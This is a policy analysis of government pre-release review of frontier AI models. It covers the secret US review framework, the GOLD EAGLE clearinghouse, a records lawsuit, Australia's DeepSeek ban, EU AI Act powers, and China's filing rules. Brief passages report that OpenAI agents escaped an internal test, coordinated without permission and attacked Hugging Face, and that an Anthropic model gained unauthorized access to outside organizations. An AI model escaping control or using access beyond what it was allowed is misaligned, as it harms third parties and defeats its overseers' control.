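OpenAI could gain little from the weaknesses in the legal case for the June directive. A developer might eventually persuade a judge that access to a model isn't an export, but by then it would probably be selling a newer model. Complying also did less harm to OpenAI's business than to Anthropic's, because almost nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet.

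OpenAI still objected publicly, writing in its June 26 announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The point about defenders is its most serious, since officials had limited the model for the sake of cybersecurity. If Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, as OpenAI maintains, delaying its wider release also delays those fixes.

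OpenAI said it agreed to the limited preview as a short-term step because it was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman had privately told staff much the same.

OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9, in ChatGPT, the API and Codex, after announcing the date late on July 7. The release came 13 days after the preview began, in line with the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. But for the last eight of those days, OpenAI was holding back its best model while its main rival was selling Fable 5, which had returned on July 1.

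### Voluntary cooperation or a license

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. In July, after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official went further, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

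There is evidence for this view. A source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the June directive cannot have started the talks. OpenAI also wrote that it had chosen a phased release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Anthropic had held back its first Mythos model in April without a government order.

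But OpenAI's caution explains a staged launch better than it explains one that required approval of individual customers. The company had not anticipated that requirement and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. Smillie reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leadership before the general release. One of Axios' sources described the request as normal for powerful models, saying "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". Kessler's warning to Congress that BIS could act against companies that ignored the voluntary framework also suggests that government pressure played a part.

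Several observers concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said officials were "repurposing existing legal authorities" into a "backdoor licensing regime". His description fits the June directive better than the GPT-5.6 request, for which officials did not have to invoke any legal authority.

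The White House has the stronger legal argument. A company that sells without a mandatory license breaks the law, but nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The official's statement is still hard to believe as a description of what happened. OpenAI wanted a broad launch but was limited to about 20 customers, each of whom the government had to accept. For those two weeks the arrangement worked much like a license, except that there were no published conditions for OpenAI to meet and no deadline for the government to answer.

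Altman was more relaxed about it by July 9. He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and predicted that the next release would go more smoothly because OpenAI now knew how to handle it. But OpenAI learned this through private talks, and a smaller developer without access to the commerce secretary would have to work out the process from scratch.

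### What a court or Congress could examine

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic because Hegseth had signed a determination and Michael had written a memo. Legion LegalTech at least had Lutnick's order to challenge, but a company that wanted access to GPT-5.6 in late June had no comparable document.

Suppose a water utility in Texas asks OpenAI for GPT-5.6 to check its control software, and a government official objects to giving it access. The utility learns only that OpenAI hasn't given it access. If it sues the government, the government can reply that OpenAI decides who gets its models. The utility could sue OpenAI instead, but it would need a contract that promised it GPT-5.6 by a certain date.

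OpenAI would be better placed to sue, since it knows what officials told it. But it agreed to the limits, so it would probably have to prove that officials coerced it. The most important evidence would be what Lutnick said would happen if the company went ahead without the extra sign-offs, and the published accounts of the call don't cover that.

Congress has more options because it can request documents and testimony without first finding an order to challenge. It could request the customer lists that OpenAI submitted, the government's replies, CAISI's test results and a description of the "many changes". It could also ask which agencies had to sign off and whether any of them refused at first. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked whether other developers would receive letters like Anthropic's. Lutnick could have answered no without mentioning the restriction on GPT-5.6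 since, as far as anyone has reported, officials arranged it without sending a letter.

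## The federal framework for reviewing models before release, and its unpublished text

When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, officials were still writing the rules for such requests. President Trump had ordered these rules, a voluntary review framework, in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Officials finished the framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it, although one indicated it was unclassified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text in September, and on October 30 the government refused to release any of it. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on the order, which is public.

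### What the order sets up

Trump almost signed a nearly identical draft of the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting top AI executives, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it, while the signed version set the limit at 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

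The review scheme is in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. He gave them 60 days and required them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute, among others. The order therefore gives Commerce a modest role, although Lutnick used his own powers against Anthropic ten days after it. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce center that tested GPT-5.6.

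Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They use it to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A developer cannot look up the threshold, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The NSA could raise or lower the threshold without the public noticing. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

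The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at finding software flaws but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model on this test. The benchmark is also used only to determine which models enter the scheme, and Trump set no standard for release, such as how well a model's safeguards must withstand attack.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get access next. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property while it has the model.

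Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system, which is true in that they cannot veto the benchmark or the designation. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so its oversight before release still depends on the developer's cooperation.

The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before a model's release to "other trusted partners". The public gets the model later, though Breaking Defense described the limit as 30 days before publication. If a developer has a covered model ready on March 1 and gives the government the full 30 days, trusted partners can have it on March 31. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it to themselves, so the public might get it in April or in July. The government had GPT-5.6 for about a month, and then selected customers had it for 13 days.

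Trump also did not specify what happens if the testers find a serious problem on day 29 or have not finished by day 30. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could presumably still release the model, though it would have to consider Kessler's warning to Congress about companies that ignore the framework.

Under the order, trusted partners' early access is supposed to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Those aims would cover a water utility, but they could also cover nearly any software company. The order contains no criteria for selecting partners and no way for a rejected company to request reconsideration.

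In section 3(c) of the order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. White House officials have relied on this clause ever since, but it only prevents officials from reading section 3 as authority to require a license. In section 5, Trump left intact the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls. The June directive, which imposed a license requirement, was therefore compatible with the order, though the two seem to conflict.

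Section 5 also includes the standard clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If the government kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue for breach of the order, though it might be able to rely on a separate confidentiality agreement. The order supplies only two of the seven elements of a review procedure: a named decision-maker for one decision and a rough time limit for one stage.

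### GOLD EAGLE

Most of section 2 is about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to improve their security and to help defenders get good tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit. He also ordered the Treasury to work with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

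The clearinghouse has to keep different groups' searches for flaws from interfering with each other, check that reported flaws are real, and organize the patches. For example, a bank in Iowa and a power company in Oregon might both use a frontier model to scan the same free software library, which two volunteers maintain. Each company might find a dozen apparent flaws, some of which are on both lists and some of which aren't real. The clearinghouse would merge the lists, remove the false alarms and tell the volunteers what to fix first, work the volunteers would otherwise have to do themselves. It would then get the patch to other companies that use the library.

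The clearinghouse was due on July 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reported that it had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries and was coordinating "scanning verifications".

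The law firm K&L Gates stresses in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the review framework is separate and had its own timetable. A company could take part in one program without the other, but the two complement each other, because early access helps other defenders only if trusted partners get their findings to the people who can fix the software.

The White House did not name GOLD EAGLE's members, publish their terms or identify a law that authorizes it, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). GOLD EAGLE's information sharing appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025, and Congress has since extended them twice, most recently to September 30, 2026. At the launch, a senior official said that without another extension "this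 effort is fundamentally challenged." When Protect Democracy sued on September 1, the Senate had passed an extension to December 11, but the House had not included the extension in its own bill.

Company lawyers have good reason to care about legal protection, because a bank that reports a flaw in a supplier's software also tells the government that its own systems may be exposed. Without that protection, the bank may decide not to report the flaw.

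### What is known of the finished framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the review framework by the order's August 1 deadline. The official would not describe the contents, saying that the text being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies came to the White House to discuss the framework. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But Forlini's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the companies were reviewing a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The government has since identified a seven-page document dated July 31 as the framework. The agencies most likely had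 a complete text by the deadline and were still willing to change it.

Seven pages is short for a document that must cover testing, confidentiality and the choice of partners. The details may be in separate agreements with each company, or officials may be deciding them case by case.

Nobody outside the process knows who wrote which parts of the framework. The order assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, but the Office of the National Cyber Director has handled the records requests and received the developers' customer lists. Records from the White House science office show that its director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Nvidia's staff joined meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The week before, Nvidia's chief executive,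 Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington. Nvidia sells the chips many developers depend on, and Huang is a prominent supporter of open-source AI.

Open-source models came up in the meetings, but Axios' sources did not elaborate. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers keep their code private. According to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), the administration was already considering extending it to open models. The order does not exempt open models. Review before release would arguably matter more for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

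Axios also reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Britain's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks in both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the US would lose a useful tester if the framework excluded the institute.

The only firm information about what the government tests is the order's reference to hacking ability. Protect Democracy uses a July incident to show why more detail would help. OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later worked out from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board without permission, and that some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working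 on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's review looks for it.

The order does not require such a test. A benchmark of hacking ability measures how well a model attacks when told to, but the models at OpenAI attacked a target that nobody had given them. A review in the last month before release would also have started too late to prevent the incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing the models internally. The agencies may have added their own tests, and the July 31 text might contain them.

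Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document is still evolving, the Daily Signal reports. The second reason is weak on its own, because agencies often publish rules and then amend them, but it is consistent with the companies having reviewed a draft on August 4. The text was still secret a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

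### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Act entitles anyone to government documents unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy requested the complete text of the framework, the participants' names and terms, and the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

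Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to handle its records request faster than usual. The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search and review the records. The science office said the request had to be delivered another way, and Protect Democracy sent it again on August 25. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not respond in time to the request for faster handling.

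Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1 (No. 1:26-cv-03064). Its main argument for speed was that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so several more could pass through the review while an ordinary records case was pending. It asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to search for the records by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over those they could not lawfully withhold.

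The science office produced the first documents, totaling 132 pages, within two weeks. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Marcus published images of the first 20 pages, which are almost entirely covered by grey redaction boxes. He found almost nothing of substance apart from the involvement of Kratsios and Klein.

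On September 15, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records that identify the legal authority for both programs

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* refers to an agreement between the two sides that month. Protect Democracy probably gave up the broader search in return for a quick answer on the records it wanted most. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework.

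### The October refusal

The National Cyber Director's office answered by letter on October 30 on behalf of all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Four weeks earlier, the director, Sean Cairncross, had warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that a court can consider the claims without revealing the contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index:

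| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one Commerce letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. The agencies wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark of August 3, three days after the date on the framework. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Perhaps only some passages are secret, but then the agencies would normally have to release the rest, and they claim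 that nothing can reasonably be separated. The companies' visit on August 4 makes it even harder to accept that the document is classified, since people generally need a security clearance to read classified documents.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential. The agencies cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which GOLD EAGLE also depends on. That act protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. A report of an unpatched flaw in a bank's software would clearly qualify. The exemption is harder to apply to a framework that officials wrote themselves or to a list of a developer's customers.

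The agencies have a better case under exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. They said the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. OpenAI, for example, would not want Anthropic to see its list of first customers. This would justify withholding the names but not the criteria for choosing the partners. If written criteria exist, they are probably in the July 31 document.

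Exemption 5 lets agencies keep certain internal discussions private, including legal advice, advice to the president and debate before a decision. It fits the May 24 draft well, because the draft contains discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the framework much less well if agencies are already applying the framework. Officials had also discussed a draft with outside companies, which undermines the claim that it is internal advice.

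The May draft is also the only record on legal authority that the agencies listed. It predates the signed order by nine days, and both programs came after the order. The government may not need much authority for part of the framework, since no law stops a company from inviting officials to test its model. Choosing which private companies may use the model is a bigger step, and the agencies identified no later document explaining the legal basis for it.

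The agencies also listed nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had specifically asked for them. Either the program has no written terms, or the agencies did not find them or did not consider them covered by the request.

In a public-records lawsuit, the government has to justify each exemption it claims, and the judge can read the documents in private. The judge could therefore decide fairly quickly whether the seven pages contain anything that would help an attacker. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

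### How later models went through review

The index gives some evidence of how the government reviews models. Officials sent the 28 messages about trusted partners over 12 weeks, an average of more than two a week. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began. The single Commerce letter may well be the one in which Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to listed organizations on June 26.

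The index also suggests that the Office of the National Cyber Director vetted OpenAI's proposed customers for GPT-5.6. Developers apparently sent their lists to the Director, whose office then told them which customers were acceptable. Officials had been doing this for more than a month before they had a finished framework. The messages do not disprove the White House's claim that companies need no permission to release a model, because a developer might have been free to ignore them, but the government was evidently approving users in writing.

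Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber went through an early version of this process. Forlini reports that Google said on July 21 it had given the government access to the model before release. By then, all three of the largest American developers had worked with officials on access to at least one model.

The practice continued after the framework was finished. The last message is dated September 17, seven weeks later, so the government approved a group of early users for at least one covered model under the new framework. Bot Mutiny notes that the agencies did not say which companies take part or which models the framework covers. Some of the September messages might concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but this can't be confirmed from the index.

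The index is even less informative about Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, since developers and officials may have arranged early access to them after the period it covers. It also contains no test results or release dates for any model. Even a complete set of the approval messages would show only who got early access. To tell whether the review delayed a model or changed its safeguards, an outsider would also need to know when the government received the model, what the testers found, and when the developer had originally planned to release it.

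## Restrictions under published rules in Australia, the European Union and China

The US review framework is secret, but other governments have restricted AI under published rules. In February 2025 Australia used its protective security rules to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government systems. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it can have a model taken off its market. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with a regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public.

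### Australia's removal of DeepSeek from government systems

DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's download charts in late January 2025. On February 4, Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal agencies to block DeepSeek's products and delete any copies they found. The order took effect at 10:30 that night, according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*.

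Foster's power came from government policy, not from a law about AI. In November 2024 the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, had directed the heads of departments and agencies to comply with the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's minimum security standards. The Department of Home Affairs' *Security of government business* reproduces the directive. Under the framework, the secretary may issue a direction to manage a security risk to the government after considering advice from its technical authorities. Agency heads must follow the direction.

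The department can also use the power to require a repair instead of a ban, where a repair would deal with the risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a direction from February 2026 that required agencies to find their Cisco networking systems, update them and check for intrusions.

The DeepSeek direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are essentially the federal departments and most agencies. It does not cover corporate bodies such as Australia Post and NBN Co, the national broadband company, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*. Public servants could keep DeepSeek on personal phones that did not connect to government networks, and the public could still use it.

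Foster's stated reasons were that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could obtain it through "extrajudicial directions" that conflict with Australian law. The Chinese authorities might therefore get whatever a public servant typed into the chatbot. She was worried about where the data went, whereas American officials in June 2026 were worried about what Fable 5 could do.

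The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* is a parallel ruling for the state's own agencies, and its definitions follow this reasoning closely. It does not cover an open-source language model if the entire code is available for inspection, the agency runs the model on a government system, and suitable protections are in place. A medical file that a clerk pastes into DeepSeek's app leaves the country, but it stays on the state's own server if the clerk uses a copy of the model running there.

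The federal exemptions allow an agency to use DeepSeek only where it needs to for national security or regulatory work, including law enforcement. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* contrasts this with the 2023 TikTok ban, under which an agency's chief security officer could approve use for any "legitimate business reason". South Australia also requires each exemption to have a time limit.

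The direction has a named decision-maker and published reasons, but few of the other elements of a review procedure. An "unacceptable level of security risk" is more a conclusion than a standard, and a supplier could not use it to check a product in advance. Foster relied on threat analysis that the government did not publish. The framework's page on directions mentions no notice to the supplier, no chance to reply and no appeal, because a direction is addressed to agencies. On paper, American procurement law gives suppliers more protection, since section 4713 gave Anthropic the right to respond and to challenge the decision in court.

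But DeepSeek had less at stake than Anthropic. Foster was deciding what software the government would run on its own machines, and she didn't try to stop contractors or anyone else from dealing with DeepSeek. Most organizations make such decisions without holding a hearing.

Burke called the approach "country-agnostic". In October 2025, Foster issued a further direction that told agencies to remove everything on a central deny list by the end of that month. According to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*, the only entries public at the time were TikTok, DeepSeek and the Russian security company Kaspersky. A list of two Chinese products and one Russian company does not look country-agnostic, but Foster's stated reason depends on what a foreign government can make a company do, so the supplier's home country is bound to matter.

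The ban is apparently still in force. The department still lists the direction, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives no revocation date. The US government did not order DeepSeek off its civilian agencies' systems until October 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reported.

### How the European Union can restrict a model

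The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models somewhat like other products on the European market. Providers generally have to keep technical documentation unless the model is free and open-source. This exemption does not apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Their providers also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate this itself, whereas in the United States it can find out whether its model is covered only through the NSA's classified process.

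The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. If, for example, a laboratory tells the office that a chatbot's filters miss a whole class of hacking requests, the office can start with an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider or go straight to a formal request for documents. *Article 91* of the rules requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

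If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

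The European Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. When the Commission picks an expert, it has to consider the expert's business ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to the choice.

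This is far more intrusive than anything in President Trump's voluntary scheme. It also creates a security risk, because weights are valuable and a thief could target each additional person with access. The regulation addresses this risk mainly by requiring experts to follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential.

After these steps, or in some cases without them, the Commission can act against the model. It has three main instruments:

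| | Measure under Article 93 | Urgent interim measure | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission can do | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Among other things, keep the model off the market | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What it has to find | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | An apparent infringement, and an urgent risk of serious damage | An infringement, or a refusal to cooperate or to carry out a requested measure |
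| When the provider can reply | Beforehand, with at least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent | As soon as possible afterwards, if urgency ruled out an earlier hearing | After preliminary findings, with at least 21 days |

Article 93 uses the term "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks the fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

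*Article 93* of the EU AI Act sets a weaker standard for its most drastic measures than for reducing a risk. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The next clause, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, is subject only to the general words "where necessary and appropriate". A court would probably read proportionality into those words, since EU law already requires it of the Commission. But developers cannot tell from the article what would get a model recalled.

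### The provider's rights in Europe

The AI Act takes many of the provider's rights from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an older product safety law that governs how authorities deal with unsafe goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that explains this and describes the rights as a safeguard for providers. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how and by when to challenge it. Before the authority acts, the company has at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

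The June directive would have failed this test on at least two points. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and he did not tell Anthropic how to contest the order.

Providers have the fullest rights only when the Commission wants to impose a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and every document they mention, with business secrets blacked out. It gives the rest of the file, except its own internal documents, to a small group of outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the provider. They normally receive it without redactions and may not pass it on. The provider then has at least three weeks to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.

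This arrangement handles the problem of sharing evidence about a jailbreak fairly well. If a report contains instructions for getting around a filter, the provider's experts can study it without the Commission publishing it. But the July regulation provides access to the file only when there are preliminary findings in a fine case. A provider facing only a request to withdraw its model has to rely on the general right to be heard and to know the grounds, which may not let it see the evidence.

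A provider can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts. Suing does not suspend the decision, so a company that wants its model back on sale during the case must also ask the court for a temporary order. It is less clear when a company can sue over a "request" under Article 93. The Commission could argue that a request is not binding until it leads to a fine. The provider would answer that the threat of a fine makes the request an order in practice. This dispute would resemble the American argument over whether GPT-5.6 needed a license.

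### The emergency power

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can do so on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* noted this power in the draft, and the Commission kept it in the final version.

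The infringement requirement limits the Commission's power, because a provider could comply fully with the Act and still release a dangerous model, such as one that is soon jailbroken. The Commission would have to explain which obligation the provider had apparently broken, for example by pointing to a known weakness that the provider had left unfixed.

The regulation is looser on timing, with no maximum length for an interim measure and no deadline for the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. The borrowed duty to review an urgent measure promptly helps, but "promptly" could mean several weeks. A badly handled European measure could be almost as open-ended as Lutnick's order, which applied "until further notice".

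### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The procedural regulation followed on August 10, according to Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). Between the drafting and the start of enforcement, the EU also amended the AI Act. The amending law was published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Among other changes, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which labels amended passages, shows none in Articles 91 to 93.

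The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules. More than 30 providers received them, the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

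On September 11, a journalist asked the European Commission about OpenAI's runaway agents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not say what would make a case extreme.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered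 documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case because OpenAI was testing the models internally, while much of the Act concerns products on the European market. If the Act does not apply, the Commission has detailed powers over models sold in Europe but perhaps none over a more dangerous model that has not been released.

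Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reading replies from more than 30 companies would keep a team of that size busy for a while, even without an emergency. By early December 2026, no restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model under the Act had become public.

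### China's assessment and filing system

China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it also began requiring companies to complete a security assessment and registration for a generative AI service before the public can use it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a chatbot that a bank builds only for its own staff, or a model that a laboratory has not released.

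Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which include nearly any general chatbot, must complete the assessment and filing. The company first tests its own model and training data. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which reviews them and forwards the application to the national office. Officials may also test the service. A successful applicant gets a filing number and appears on a public list. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model usually only has to register with its local office.

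A technical document of February 2024, which China has since developed into a national standard, lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. American officials published no comparable limit when they asked for stronger filters on Fable 5.

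Officials still have discretion despite the numerical pass mark, because somebody has to judge each answer. Suppose a travel company in Chengdu tests its chatbot with 1,000 questions, counts 60 bad answers and passes with 94%. An official then decides that another 50 answers, all about Taiwan, conflict with "core socialist values", which the Interim Measures require providers to uphold. The score falls to 89% and the chatbot fails, although the company followed the published method.

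Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that this discretion turned registration into licensing. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes a registry that began as a light requirement companies met after launching a product, until regulators began withholding approval if they were not satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. Loesel was writing to oppose government review in the United States and had a reason to stress the worst of the Chinese example. But the description fits the rules, since a company that needs a filing number before launch needs permission, whatever the procedure is called.

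By the end of March 2025, China's regulator had announced 346 generative AI services that had completed its filing process, and it has added more since. The total does not show how hard approval is to get, because it leaves out companies that officials rejected, told to revise their models or kept waiting. The Interim Measures set no deadline for deciding on a filing and do not require officials to give a rejected company written reasons.

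The Interim Measures also let officials act after launch. Officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are "serious", a term the Measures do not define.

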